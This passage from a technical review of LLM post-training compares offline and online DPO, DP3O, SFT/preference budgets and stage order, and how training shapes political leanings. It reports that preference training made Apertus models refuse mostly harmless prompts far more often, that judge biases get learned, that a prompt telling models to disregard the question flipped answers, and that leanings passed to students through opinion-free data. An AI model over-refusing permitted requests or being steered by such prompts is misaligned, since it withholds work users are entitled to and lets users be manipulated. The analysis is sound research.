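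If this explanation is right, online training should have less of an advantage when checking a reply is as hard as writing it. The explanation also assumes that the simple judge stays accurate on the new replies. Tang and colleagues measured falling accuracy, which limits how far this assumption holds.

The puzzle does not arise when the judge has learned from other data. Yu et al. and Xu et al. both used judges that added outside information, so gains in their pipelines could come from that information as well as from fresh replies.

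### DP3O: an offline substitute

If a separate judge explains part of the advantage, offline training might be able to use one too. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) tested this idea in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* with a method called DP3O. They first train a preference model on the offline pairs, then use DPO to train on both the original labels and the preference model's estimated probabilities.

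Let $\hat p$ be the estimated probability that the chosen reply really is the better one. DP3O replaces the certain label with a target $q$:

$$q = \alpha + (1-\alpha)\hat p, \qquad L_{\text{DP3O}} = -q\log\sigma(\beta\Delta) - (1-q)\log\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$$

As before, $\Delta$ is the gap between the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected replies. The setting $\alpha$ controls how much the original label counts, and $\alpha = 1$ gives ordinary DPO.

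This target has the same effect as conflicting labels, so the loss for each uncertain pair is lowest at a finite gap. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\hat p = 0.75$, that gap is 11 when $\alpha = 0$ and 19 when $\alpha = 0.5$. If $\alpha = 0$ and $\hat p$ is below 0.5, training favours the reply that the dataset marks as rejected.

Zhang and colleagues compared the methods on a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, with a larger reward model as the source of true preferences. Iterative DPO used three rounds, each with a third of the prompts. The table gives the average of two win rates, one against the starting model and one against the dataset's chosen replies.

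| Method | Average win rate | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 63.3% | 0.92 |
| DP3O | 68.0% | 1.55 |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | 41.2% | – |
| Iterative DPO, round 2 | 61.8% | – |
| Iterative DPO, round 3 | 72.7% | 2.67 |

DP3O closed about half of the gap between offline and iterative DPO, and took 42% less time than iterative DPO. The paper calls the two methods comparable, but iterative DPO is still 4.7 points ahead. Fresh replies could account for this difference.

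Two other experiments support the idea that a separate preference model has an easier task. In the first, the preference model was better than the DPO model at picking the best and worst of 2 to 16 replies. In the second, only the DPO model could memorise randomly flipped labels, which suggests that the preference model is less able to fit noise.

The gains were smaller in ordinary training on UltraFeedback. Mistral 7B scored 17.6 on AlpacaEval 2 with DP3O, compared with 15.1 with DPO, and Llama 3 8B scored 19.3, compared with 18.2. MT-Bench scores were the same for both methods. This comparison did not include iterative DPO.

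### On-policy pairs in LIONs

Yu and colleagues tested whether a small number of on-policy pairs could replace a large offline dataset. All the on-policy runs continued from the checkpoint trained on 10,000 offline pairs, with Pair-RM as the judge.

| Training | Open LLM Leaderboard | Arena-Hard (modified) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 54.67 | 8.8 |
| 10,000 offline pairs | 55.31 | 12.7 |
| 100,000 offline pairs | 55.96 | 14.9 |
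| 10,000 offline + 1,000 on-policy pairs | 55.32 | 12.7 |
| 10,000 offline + 5,000 on-policy pairs | 55.31 | 13.4 |
| 10,000 offline + 10,000 on-policy pairs | 55.32 | 14.6 |

The last model nearly matched the chat score of the model trained on 100,000 offline pairs. Yu and colleagues conclude that online training needs far fewer samples for chat. The leaderboard score did not change, and they suggest that a model is unlikely to gain new knowledge from its own replies.

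The actual comparison is between 20,000 pairs in total and 100,000. It also leaves out the five replies the model had to write for each on-policy pair, or 50,000 in the largest of these runs. A developer who already has the 100,000 offline pairs may not save any compute by using the on-policy method.

The source of the gain is uncertain too. The on-policy stage used a different judge and only UltraFeedback prompts, which made up less than a quarter of the offline pool. It also gave the model more training, and in another experiment, longer training on the same 10,000 offline pairs had raised the chat score to 13.2. A run with 10,000 new offline pairs from UltraFeedback would help separate these effects. The rise from 12.7 to 14.6 is also only slightly larger than the standard error of each score, about 1.5 points.

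The final models used all 60,000 on-policy pairs. This stage raised Llama-3-8B's Arena-Hard score from 19.1 to 22.0 and its AlpacaEval 2 score from 21.8 to 26.8, but its leaderboard average by only 0.1. For Gemma-2b, Arena-Hard rose by 0.4, AlpacaEval 2 by 0.8 and the leaderboard average by 0.6. The pattern of gains mainly in chat is therefore clearer in the larger model.

Li estimates a 9-point gap between online and offline methods in OXRL, but these methods also used different losses, which may explain some or all of the gap.

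### Choosing a schedule for Apertus 1.5 8B

Xu and colleagues compared offline and online DPO on several checkpoints of the 8B model. In the first experiments, a software error caused all the "online" replies to come from the starting model instead of the current one. These runs therefore tested on-policy data that was not updated during training.

| Training | Change in average score |
|---|---|
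| Offline DPO | +3.7 |
| On-policy replies from the starting model | +4.4 |
| Offline DPO, then on-policy replies from the resulting model | +5.4 |

Training on the model's own replies worked slightly better than training on the offline data, even without fresh samples. The advantage depended on the learning rate. The gain was only 3.3 points at a rate five times lower and 3.2 points at a rate twice as high.

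A later experiment started from another SFT checkpoint and compared four ways of combining the data. In the mixture, each online update also included 256 offline pairs. Xu and colleagues used the development tests, but not the held-out tests, to guide their choices.

| Training | Development average | Held-out average | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 51.4 | 49.3 | 20.4 |
| Offline | 54.0 | 50.8 | 49.9 |
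| Online | 54.6 | 52.0 | 38.6 |
| Offline, then online | 55.4 | 53.5 | 49.4 |
| Mixture | 55.5 | 53.8 | 41.1 |

Online DPO beat offline DPO by 0.6 points on the development average, but about two thirds of that lead came from SQuADv2, a reading test. On AlpacaEval 2, offline DPO was 11 points ahead. In Yu and colleagues' work, by contrast, on-policy pairs helped chat most. One possible reason for the difference is that much stronger models wrote most of the chosen replies in the offline Apertus data.

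The two combined methods had the highest averages. But when Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison on the four final SFT checkpoints, online DPO alone matched the mixture. They chose online DPO alone for the released 8B model because it was simpler. They ran these comparisons on SFT checkpoints, whereas the released model started online DPO after RLVR.

### Why the 70B model needed offline pairs

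The settings that worked for the 8B model did not suit the 70B model. In a test on the older Apertus 1.0 70B SFT model, they shortened the average reply from 280 to 160 tokens. The coding score fell from 60.5 to 44.3 and the mathematics score from 27.2 to 20.7. A lower learning rate and a higher $\beta$ avoided most of this damage and raised the overall average from 46.3 to about 49.

Apertus 1.5 70B had a further problem. RLVR had already shortened its replies from 367 to 253 tokens on average. Xu and colleagues compared three ways of continuing from that checkpoint:

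| Measure | After RLVR | Offline DPO | Online DPO | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall average | 54.0 | 56.1 | 55.5 | 55.6 |
| Chat | 19.5 | 39.5 | 24.2 | 24.4 |
| Knowledge | 59.4 | 56.4 | 61.7 | 61.7 |
| Average reply length (tokens) | 253 | 501 | 231 | 242 |
| Degenerate replies | 10.6% | 10.6% | 2.2% | 1.1% |

Offline DPO doubled the length of the replies and greatly improved chat, but it lowered the knowledge score and left the share of degenerate replies unchanged. Online DPO improved knowledge and removed most of the degenerate replies, but kept the remaining replies short. Because the methods had complementary strengths, Xu and colleagues ran offline DPO and then online DPO.

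A model that writes only short replies gives the judge few long ones to choose from, whereas offline data can include longer replies from other models. The judge's instructions for scoring helpfulness favour concise replies, which may also have contributed. The experiments do not separate these explanations.

### Results for the released models

The complete preference stage raised the development average from 49.3% to 54.8% for the 8B model and from 55.3% to 61.2% for the 70B model. The table gives the gains in percentage points. Charter alignment measures how well replies follow Apertus's published values.

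| Tests | 8B: online DPO | 70B: offline, then online DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Development average | 5.5 | 5.9 |
| Held-out average | 2.4 | 0.7 |
| Knowledge | 13.0 | 2.3 |
| Mathematics | 4.1 | 4.8 |
| Reasoning | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| Safety | 3.9 | 5.4 |
| Chat | 8.7 | 25.9 |
| Tool use | 13.1 | 12.5 |
| Charter alignment | 22.5 | 21.3 |

The gains were much smaller on the six held-out tests. These cover knowledge, reasoning and mathematics but not chat or tool use, where many of the largest gains occurred. The smaller gains may reflect this difference in content as well as some overfitting to the development tests.

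Both models also improved in the mode where they write out their reasoning before answering, although DPO training did not use that mode. The development average in that mode rose by 4.2 points for the 8B model and 6.6 points for the 70B model.

### What caused the gain in knowledge

The 13-point knowledge gain at 8B seems to contradict Yu and colleagues' finding that on-policy pairs do not add knowledge. The individual scores explain most of the difference. Six tests have average gains that match the reported figures at both model sizes:

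| Test (8B model) | After SFT | After RLVR | After online DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 65.8 | 66.6 | 70.7 |
| MMLU-Pro | 40.1 | 43.0 | 49.4 |
| TruthfulQA | 48.1 | 50.8 | 58.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 50.8 | 27.6 | 75.5 |
| SQuADv2 | 10.1 | 13.5 | 30.8 |
| HellaSwag | 72.7 | 71.4 | 66.9 |

CommonsenseQA alone contributes 8 of the 13 points. RLVR had reduced the model's score on it to 27.6%, not far above the 20% expected from guessing among five options. The base model had scored 62.3%, so the RLVR model almost certainly still had much of the knowledge.

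This test compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the answer options. RLVR probably disrupted those probabilities, and online DPO restored them. In the earlier experiment that started from an SFT checkpoint with a score of 74.5%, online DPO raised the score by only 0.4 points.

SQuADv2 accounts for another 3 points of the average gain. It measures how closely a short answer matches the reference text, so changing the form of the answers can change the score. Without these two tests, the average gain is 3.3 points.

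The remaining gains on MMLU and MMLU-Pro may be real improvements in how the model uses what it knows, since it could reason before answering on both tests. Xu and colleagues also used a much larger judge than Yu and colleagues did, and about 24 times as many prompts as the latter's largest controlled on-policy run. Xu and colleagues' results therefore do not show that a model learns new facts from its own replies.

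### Learning the judge's preferences

In online DPO, the same model writes both replies in a pair, so the main consistent difference between chosen and rejected replies is whatever the judge rewards. Even a small bias in the judge can have a large effect. If 12 replies are equally good and the judge scores bullet points slightly higher, a reply with bullet points will usually rank first and one without them last. Training then makes bullet points more common in the next batch.

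Zhang and colleagues trained a judge on preference data with some of the labels flipped, and showed how badly a poor judge can affect iterative training.

| Method | Average win rate, 30% of labels flipped | Average win rate, 45% of labels flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| DP3O | 59.6% | 39.9% |
| Iterative DPO, round 3 | 54.4% | 11.3% |

Iterative DPO still beat offline DPO with 30% of the labels wrong, but with 45% wrong it got worse in every round and ended up winning only 17% of comparisons with its starting model. Selecting the highest-scored and lowest-scored replies may worsen this decline, because extreme scores often contain the judge's largest errors.

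Xu and colleagues used Qwen3-235B in their offline stage to score truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following. These four scores were closely correlated, so the online stage used helpfulness alone. Before using the smaller Qwen3.6-27B as the online judge, they compared it with Qwen3-235B on three public tests of judges. The smaller model matched or beat the larger one, scoring 84.0, 76.5 and 83.3 against 77.5, 76.1 and 79.3.

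The new judge picked the right reply in only 46% of cases that tested exact instructions, and such instructions made up about 15% of the training prompts. This did no obvious harm to the 8B model, whose IFEval score rose from 85.8 to 89.6, but the 70B model's score fell by one point.

Offline pairs can also reflect the judge model's preferences. Xu and colleagues counted how often each of their 24 models supplied the chosen and rejected replies. Qwen models wrote 76% of the chosen replies, and the judge, also a Qwen model, wrote 22%. Three small models from other families wrote 73% of the rejected ones. Despite the large pool, the data therefore consistently contrasted two groups of teachers. The strongest models should often win, but Xu and colleagues say they cannot rule out that the judge favoured its own replies.

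Chat tests with a different judge offer only a partial check. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the 8B model's score rose from 20.6 to 32.7 on AlpacaEval 2 and from 19.7 to 33.6 on Arena-Hard. On a newer version of Arena-Hard, with o3-mini as the judge, the score stayed at 2.1. That test may be too hard for an 8B model to show progress, or the gains may depend partly on how each judge scores answers.

The preference stage also made both models refuse far more often. On a set of prompts that look harmful but are mostly harmless, the refusal rate rose from 7.6% to 79.0% for the 8B model and from 24.7% to 67.6% for the 70B model. Some of these prompts justify a refusal, so the rise is more informative than the exact rates. About 11% of the training prompts came from safety datasets, and if the judge scored cautious replies to those prompts highly, the models could have learned to refuse more widely.

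## Dividing a budget among the stages, and their order

Most of the experiments so far varied one stage of post-training and kept the others fixed. But several studies suggest that the best choice at one stage depends on the others. A little SFT can make later preference data much more useful, and the SFT checkpoint with the highest score does not always become the best final model.

### Splitting an annotation budget

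Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, studied how to divide a fixed number of training examples between SFT and DPO. They did more than 1,000 training runs on Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 base models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Budgets ranged from 100 to 20,000 examples, and SFT received 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or none of each. They trained separate models for four tasks: summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful replies, following checkable instructions and solving school mathematics problems.

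SFT alone gave the best results with fewer than about 1,000 examples. With larger budgets, the models generally did better as the share of preference data rose, as long as some of the budget still went to SFT. On every task except instruction following, 5,000 examples with a quarter used for SFT did about as well as 20,000 with three quarters used for SFT. The pattern was similar with KTO in place of DPO. In mathematics, even the best split was only modestly better than SFT alone.

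SFT's advantage at small budgets may be partly due to the training settings. Both stages made two passes over their data with 16 examples per update, so DPO on 100 pairs made only about 12 updates. DPO's learning rate was also a tenth of SFT's. Some of these DPO runs may have barely changed the model, as happened when Yu and colleagues trained on 1,000 pairs.

### What the examples cost

These comparisons count an SFT example and a preference pair as equally expensive. For the mathematics data, GPT-4o wrote the SFT replies and scored the replies in the preference pairs. At prices from February 2025, this cost $0.0023 per SFT example and $0.0011 per preference example. At those rates, 10,000 examples would cost:

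| SFT examples | Preference examples | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0 | $23 |
| 7,500 | 2,500 | $20 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | $17 |
| 2,500 | 7,500 | $14 |
| 0 | 10,000 | $11 |

A split that favours preference data is therefore cheaper as well as more effective at larger budgets. Raghavendra and colleagues also simulated other prices, with an SFT example costing from a fifth to ten times as much as a preference example. Spending more on SFT gave better results only when the budget was small or SFT examples were much cheaper. They cite estimates that human annotators cost $0.50 to $1.00 per written reply and $0.67 per preference judgement, so the two costs may be close.

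The mathematics estimate of $11 for 10,000 preference pairs leaves out the cost of the SFT data. The Llama 3.1 8B model that wrote the replies had first undergone SFT on 1,000 mathematics examples. A developer starting from nothing would need those examples too, which would add $2.30.

### Why DPO needs some SFT first

When DPO started directly from a base model, the smaller models improved little or not at all on any task. Larger models eventually got better at summarising and following instructions, but made only modest progress in mathematics. Using a small part of the budget, less than 10%, for SFT before DPO improved results on tests such as GSM8K by 15 to 20%.

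One GSM8K question shows the difference. Two pairs of heels cost $33 and $66, together $5 less than a pair of boots, so the boots cost $104. The table gives each model's answer and its average reply length on 50 test questions. The training replies averaged 457 characters.

| Training of the Llama 8B base model | Average length (characters) | Answer to the boots question |
|---|---|---|
| None | 289 | $200, with no working |
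| 1,000 SFT examples | 426 | $94, with clear steps but one mistake |
| 10,000 preference pairs | 568 | No answer; it repeats one line |
| 1,000 SFT examples, then 9,000 pairs | 446 | $104, with clear steps |

The instructions asked for numbered steps followed by the final number, but the base model often gave only a word or phrase. Raghavendra and colleagues suggest that step-by-step solutions differed too much from the base model's usual replies, and that DPO's distance constraint discouraged the model from producing them. Lowering $\beta$, which loosens this constraint, slightly improved the mathematics scores.

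Another possible explanation is that the two replies in each mathematics pair differed little in format. An SFT model wrote both, so both probably contained numbered steps in most cases, and the base model would have learned little about format from them. Pairs that contrast a worked solution with a bare answer might have helped it more, but the study did not test them.

### Whether SFT scores predict final scores

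Developers often start reinforcement learning from the SFT checkpoint with the highest benchmark score. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, tested this practice by training hundreds of models of up to 12 billion parameters with SFT and then with GRPO. They measured the average score on seven mathematics tests.

Higher SFT scores usually led to higher final scores, but with important exceptions:

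- Eight passes over the same SFT data produced a higher SFT score than two passes, but a clearly lower score after GRPO.
- Training on the shortest solutions raised the SFT score faster than training on random ones, but led to a lower final score.
- More SFT data greatly improved the SFT score of Qwen3 4B, but made almost no difference to its score after GRPO.

In most experiments, two passes over half of the examples worked better than one pass over all of them, both before and after GRPO.

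Kang and colleagues looked for measurements that would predict the final result better. One was the model's loss on held-out SFT examples, which rises when the model overfits. The other was pass@64, the probability that at least one of 64 sampled answers is correct. If a model gives $n$ answers to a question and $c$ of them are correct, the estimate for any $k$ up to $n$ is:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

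The fraction is the chance that $k$ answers drawn from the $n$ are all wrong. For example, if 4 of 256 answers are correct, pass@1 is 1.6%, but pass@64 is 69%. Such a question is still useful for GRPO, because a large enough group of answers will often contain a correct one to reinforce.

The table shows how well each measurement ranked the SFT checkpoints by their scores after GRPO. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

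| What varied in SFT | Model | SFT score | Held-out loss | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples and passes | Llama 3 8B | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| | Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Choice of examples | Llama 3 8B | 0.69 | – | 0.94 |
| | Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.70 | – | 0.98 |

Held-out loss is not a fair way to compare models trained on different kinds of examples, since each may do best on examples like those it was trained on. Pass@64 avoids this problem but requires many samples; Kang and colleagues drew 256 answers per question to measure it. Held-out loss was useful here, but in Yu and colleagues' DPO results, chat scores improved while the loss on held-out pairs rose.

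In the Apertus 1.5 report, Xu and colleagues cite Kang and colleagues for the view that SFT can limit what reinforcement learning explores later, and *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) for the opposite view, that stronger SFT on reasoning can improve the starting point. The two views are compatible. When Kang and colleagues trained Mistral NeMo on more examples from the SFT dataset released with *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, both its SFT score and its final score rose. Whether a higher SFT score helps therefore seems to depend on how the developer achieved it, since new examples can teach the model more, while extra passes may only fit it more closely to the examples it already has.

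### What SFT must supply

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, created a case in which three models had nearly the same SFT score but very different results after reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on arithmetic modulo 11, replacing the numbers 0 to 10 with arbitrary symbols to make the task unfamiliar.

In evaluation problems, the model must find the result from a starting number and a list of operations. For example, starting at 5, adding 3 and multiplying by 4 gives 32, which leaves a remainder of 10. In inversion problems, the model is given the result and must find the starting number. Each SFT solution used either forward reasoning, which applies the operations in order and suits evaluation problems, or backward reasoning, which undoes them from the end and suits inversion problems. Either strategy can solve both types, but the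 less natural one requires harder algebra.

One model learned only forward reasoning, one only backward reasoning, and one a random mixture of the two. After SFT, all three solved about 80% of problems with 2 to 5 operations. The table gives their accuracy on harder problems with 6 to 9 operations, before and after GRPO.

| Strategy in SFT data | After SFT | After GRPO on 2–5 operations | After GRPO on 6–9 operations |
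|---|---|---|---|
| Backward only | 24.5% | 18.4% | 50.8% |
| Forward only | 57.0% | 48.0% | 58.3% |
| Both | 47.0% | 60.0% | 95.7% |

After SFT, the model that could use both strategies chose between them at random. Within about 40 updates of GRPO, it had learned which strategy to use for each type of problem. The other two models could each use only one strategy. On the type of problem that did not suit it, they solved only 11 to 12% of the harder problems after GRPO, compared with about 9% for random guessing, so GRPO was probably rewarding mostly lucky guesses there.

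Before GRPO, the forward-only model was 10 points ahead of the mixed model on the harder problems, but afterwards it was 37 points behind. Pass@64 would not have helped predict this, because 64 random guesses among 11 possible answers almost always include the right one. It is more useful on tests where guesses rarely succeed.

GRPO also made the strategies themselves more reliable only when the training problems were hard enough. Training on problems with 2 to 5 operations did not improve the models with only one strategy, and it improved the mixed model mainly by making it better at choosing a strategy.

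In another experiment, Krishnamurthy and colleagues chained several problems together, so that each answer became part of the next problem. When the SFT data included chains of two problems, the model learned to solve chains of three to five through GRPO. Without these examples, GRPO did not improve performance on chains, although the model could solve the individual problems. All of these results come from one small model and an artificial task. Earlier research found that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has, so the need for chained examples in the SFT data may depend on the task.

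### Reasoning traces in Apertus 1.5

Reasoning traces, the written working that comes before a visible answer, are one way to teach such strategies. Xu and colleagues trained versions of the Apertus 1.5 8B base model on the same conversations with and without traces written by stronger models. When the models could reason before answering, training on traces raised mathematics scores by 7 to 18 points but lowered scores on IFEval and Multi-IF, a multi-turn test of instruction following, by 12 to 14 points. About a quarter of the traces the models produced became repetitive and never reached an answer.

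For the released models, Xu and colleagues therefore used traces for only some prompts. An auxiliary model tried each checkable prompt eight times. They kept a direct answer for prompts it solved at least once and used a verified trace for those it never solved. As a result, 99% of the filtered instruction-following prompts had no trace, compared with 12% in the largest mathematics dataset.

They then tested whether gains from SFT would last through reinforcement learning. They started from two checkpoints, one trained on text and the other on text, image and audio data, both with reasoning traces. They trained each checkpoint in separate GRPO runs on mathematics, general reasoning and instruction following, using only text prompts.

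| | Text with traces | Text, images and audio with traces |
|---|---|---|
| SFT conversations per pass | 3.48 million | 7.40 million |
| SFT tokens over two passes | 10.2 billion | 27.5 billion |
| SFT updates | 1,211 | 3,290 |
| Change during GRPO: mathematics | Improved | Improved more |
| Change during GRPO: reasoning | Improved | Improved equally, keeping its lead |
| Change during GRPO: instruction following | Scores converged | Scores converged |

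The lead in mathematics and reasoning lasted through 200 updates of GRPO, even though the prompts contained no images or audio. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the multimodal reasoning traces. But the second checkpoint was also trained on more than twice as much SFT data, so the extra conversations or longer training could explain some of the lead. No GRPO run in this comparison started from a checkpoint trained without traces, and each result comes from a single run.

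### Models that match after SFT

Data seen before SFT can also affect how a model responds to later training. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, started from a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 checkpoint that had seen 49 billion tokens. They trained six copies for another 500 million tokens, each on a different kind of text. All six then went through the same SFT and the same DPO on UltraFeedback, repeated with three seeds.

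The main comparison is between two copies of the model, one that finished base training on ordinary web text and one that finished on safety text. The safety text contained harmful requests, unsafe draft replies and criticism of those drafts. After SFT, the web copy refused 89.5% of harmful requests and the safety copy refused 88.2%. Later training reduced refusals in both, but much less in the safety copy.

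| Training after SFT | Refusals lost, web text (points) | Refusals lost, safety text (points) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on UltraFeedback | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| GRPO on greatest common divisors | 16.9 | 6.1 |
| GRPO on an arithmetic puzzle | 18.2 | 10.5 |

The two copies learned both arithmetic tasks equally well, so learning less does not explain why the safety copy kept its refusals. A similar difference appeared after DPO in Pythia, another model family, although the two Pythia copies were less closely matched after SFT.

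The order of the text also mattered. Two more copies were trained on the same web and safety text, but in opposite orders. DPO reduced refusals by an average of 21 points when the safety text came last and 36 points when it came first. Text about how AI models should behave did not consistently limit this drop, even though it contained more explicit refusal language than the safety text.

The match after SFT is weaker evidence about general ability than about refusals. These small models scored about 25% on MMLU, the score expected from guessing among four options, so the test could not distinguish them. The safety copy was also more likely to refuse harmless requests. A separate classifier found little or no difference in how harmful the two copies' outputs were, so refusing more often did not clearly make the model safer.

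The effect may be small in fully trained models. When Lu and colleagues added the same 500 million tokens after about 500 billion tokens of base training, the advantage of safety text fell from 9.1 points to 3.0, with wide variation between seeds. After 4 trillion tokens, it was about 0.5 points. Keeping the original proportion of about 1% would then have taken 40 billion added tokens.

However, developers change the data near the end of full-scale base training. Xu and colleagues found that adding a small share of instruction examples to the last phase improved mathematics, coding and instruction following. Repeating those examples five times raised benchmark scores further but worsened safety behaviour, because the model overfitted the few refusals among them.

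### DPO before or after RLVR

Olmo 3 puts DPO before RLVR, while Apertus 1.5 puts it after. Both orders have plausible advantages. Starting with DPO may improve the replies RLVR learns from, and ending with RLVR keeps the last stage focused on answers that a program can check. Ending with DPO gives developers a chance to repair side effects of RLVR, such as the very short replies of Apertus 1.5 70B.

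Xu and colleagues provide some evidence on whether the two stages do the same work. They compared several paths from the same 8B SFT checkpoint on two tests of instruction following:

| Training after SFT | IFEval | Multi-IF |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.2 | 74.0 |
| Offline DPO | 80.0 | 77.2 |
| Online DPO | 86.1 | 81.4 |
| RLVR | 85.8 | 83.0 |
| RLVR, then online DPO | 89.6 | 84.5 |

Online DPO and RLVR brought similar gains, even though only RLVR used programs to check whether the model followed the instructions. The two stages therefore overlap on this skill. Using both gave the highest scores, which suggests that each also added something the other did not. But the 8B model's scores were still rising when Xu and colleagues stopped RLVR, so a longer RLVR stage might have achieved some of the same gain.

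None of these paths puts DPO before RLVR. Comparing the released Olmo 3 and Apertus 1.5 models would not isolate the effect of stage order either, because they differ in their base models, data and settings. Researchers have studied how stage order affects the opinions a model expresses, but apparently no one has published a controlled test of how these two orders affect capability.

Order can matter within reinforcement learning. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AceReason-Nemotron*, found that training on code led to higher LiveCodeBench scores when the model had first gone through reinforcement learning on mathematics. That model had also received more training in total, so the gain may not come from the order alone.

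A fair test of whether DPO or RLVR should come first would run both orders from the same SFT checkpoint, with the same prompts and number of updates in each stage. Each order would also need its own tuned settings, since a learning rate that suits DPO after SFT may not suit it after RLVR.

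## Effects on behaviour that benchmarks miss

A benchmark score counts correct answers to a fixed set of questions. Questions of opinion have no correct answer, so a model's leanings do not affect its score. Most benchmarks also use one wording per question and record one answer, so they don't measure how much a model's answers vary across repeated attempts or different wordings. Two training recipes can therefore produce models that score equally but behave differently.

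*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compares two versions of Olmo 3 that each solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems. When each model answered every problem 16 times and only its most common answer counted, one version's score rose by 15 points and the other's by 7. The version that gained more had twice as much variety among its correct solutions.

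Two other cases appeared earlier in this report. DPO raised Olmo 3's benchmark average but made the model more likely to give up correct answers under pressure. DPO also reduced refusals by different amounts in two models that had refused harmful requests equally often after SFT.

### Opinions in the training data

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, measured how a mixture of opinions in the training data affects the opinions a model gives. They used multiple-choice questions from US surveys by the Pew Research Center. They compared Democrats with Republicans, college graduates with people with no more than a high school education, and evangelical Protestants with everyone else. For each comparison, they kept only questions on which the two groups' most common answers fell on opposite sides of the scale.

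Twenty-five rewordings of half the questions gave 1,300 to 2,500 training examples per comparison. Each dataset had 11 versions, in which the share of examples with the first group's answer rose from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points. Three base models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B, then went through five training paths. In the main experiment, only the last stage of each path used the chosen mixture, and any earlier stages used balanced data.

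Two scores describe the result. If $p$ is the first group's share of the examples, and $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of questions on which the model gives each group's most common answer, the agreement and amplification scores are:

$$\text{Agr}(p) = \frac{n_1}{n_1+n_2}, \qquad \text{Amp}(p) = \begin{cases} \text{Agr}(p) - p & \text{if } p > 0.5 \\ p - \text{Agr}(p) & \text{if } p < 0.5 \end{cases}$$

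Suppose 70% of the examples contain the Democrats' answer. On 100 questions, the trained model agrees with the Democrats 84 times, with the Republicans 14 times and with neither group twice. Its agreement score is 84/98, or 0.86. Its amplification score is 0.86 − 0.70, or 0.16, which means it leans towards the Democrats by 16 percentage points more than its data does.

The table gives amplification in points, averaged over the three models, the three comparisons and the eight unequal mixtures that contained both groups' answers. The highest possible average is 25.

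| Training path | Questions reworded in training | Questions absent from training |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 15.4 | −5.0 |
| SFT → DPO | 16.5 | −6.6 |
| SFT → GRPO | 8.9 | −7.7 |
| SFT → DPO → GRPO | 4.4 | −10.3 |
| SFT → GRPO → DPO | 12.9 | −8.8 |

On the reworded questions, every training path exaggerated the imbalance on average, and the two paths ending in GRPO exaggerated it least. On the other questions, the models leaned in the same direction as the data, but usually less strongly. Scores on eight general benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and IFEval, did not change systematically with the data mixture, so they would not have revealed these leanings.

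Part of the exaggeration arises because Liu and colleagues recorded only the option to which the model gave the highest probability. A model that learned a 70% mixture perfectly on every question would pick the majority's answer every time, for an agreement score of 1. When they repeated the analysis with the full probabilities, the exaggeration shrank for every path, most for SFT, but did not disappear. They note that the order of the paths can change with the measure, so the ranking is less certain than the exaggeration.

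GRPO may also have scored low because it learned less from the mixture. Liu and colleagues suggest that DPO makes a model so confident that its sampled answers are nearly all the same, which leaves GRPO little to learn from. When the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, their agreement scores stayed close to the proportions in the data.

### Why balanced DPO leaves a leaning in place

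Liu and colleagues tested whether further training could remove a political leaning, starting from 11 Llama checkpoints whose agreement with the Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99. After a second round of SFT, each of the 11 agreed equally with the two parties at some mixture between 40% and 60% Democratic. Balanced DPO left the checkpoints close to where they started. With DPO, the most extreme checkpoints reached equal agreement only when the opposing party's answers made up a clear majority of the chosen replies.

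The loss functions predict this difference. On balanced data, the SFT loss is lowest when the model gives both answers the same probability, whatever its earlier leaning. DPO measures change from a reference model, which here was a copy of the checkpoint that already had the leaning. The earlier formula for conflicting labels shows that balanced pairs leave the reference model's odds unchanged, so the leaning stays. When 60% of the pairs favour one answer and $\beta = 0.1$, the value used in this study, the same formula shows that fully converged DPO multiplies the odds of that answer by about 58. DPO can therefore turn a small majority in the data into a strong preference, although training usually stops before it converges.

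The learning rate may also have contributed. SFT used a rate 40 times that of DPO and GRPO, which would make it easier to overwrite what the model had learned before.

Combining DPO and GRPO generally made leanings harder to remove. When training ended with DPO and then GRPO, 4 of the 11 Llama checkpoints and 8 of the OLMo 2 checkpoints did not reach equal agreement under any final mixture. The data therefore sets the direction of a leaning, and the choice of stages affects how strong it is and how easily developers can undo it.

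Models with similar final political leanings can differ in how easily a prompt changes their answers. One test used a prompt with instructions to disregard the question and choose the other party's answer. Among Llama models that leaned Democratic after two training stages, those that had leaned that way since the first stage switched on 14% of the questions, compared with 39% for those with a balanced first stage.

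A leaning can also spread through data that contains no opinions. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned smaller "student" models on answers from a "teacher" model that had a leaning. The questions came from GSM8K, MMLU or WinoGrande, a test of common sense. The students picked up some of the teacher's leaning in every combination of training path, survey comparison, student and source dataset. Filtering out political questions would therefore not be enough to stop students from picking up a teacher's opinions.

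### Stances in written answers

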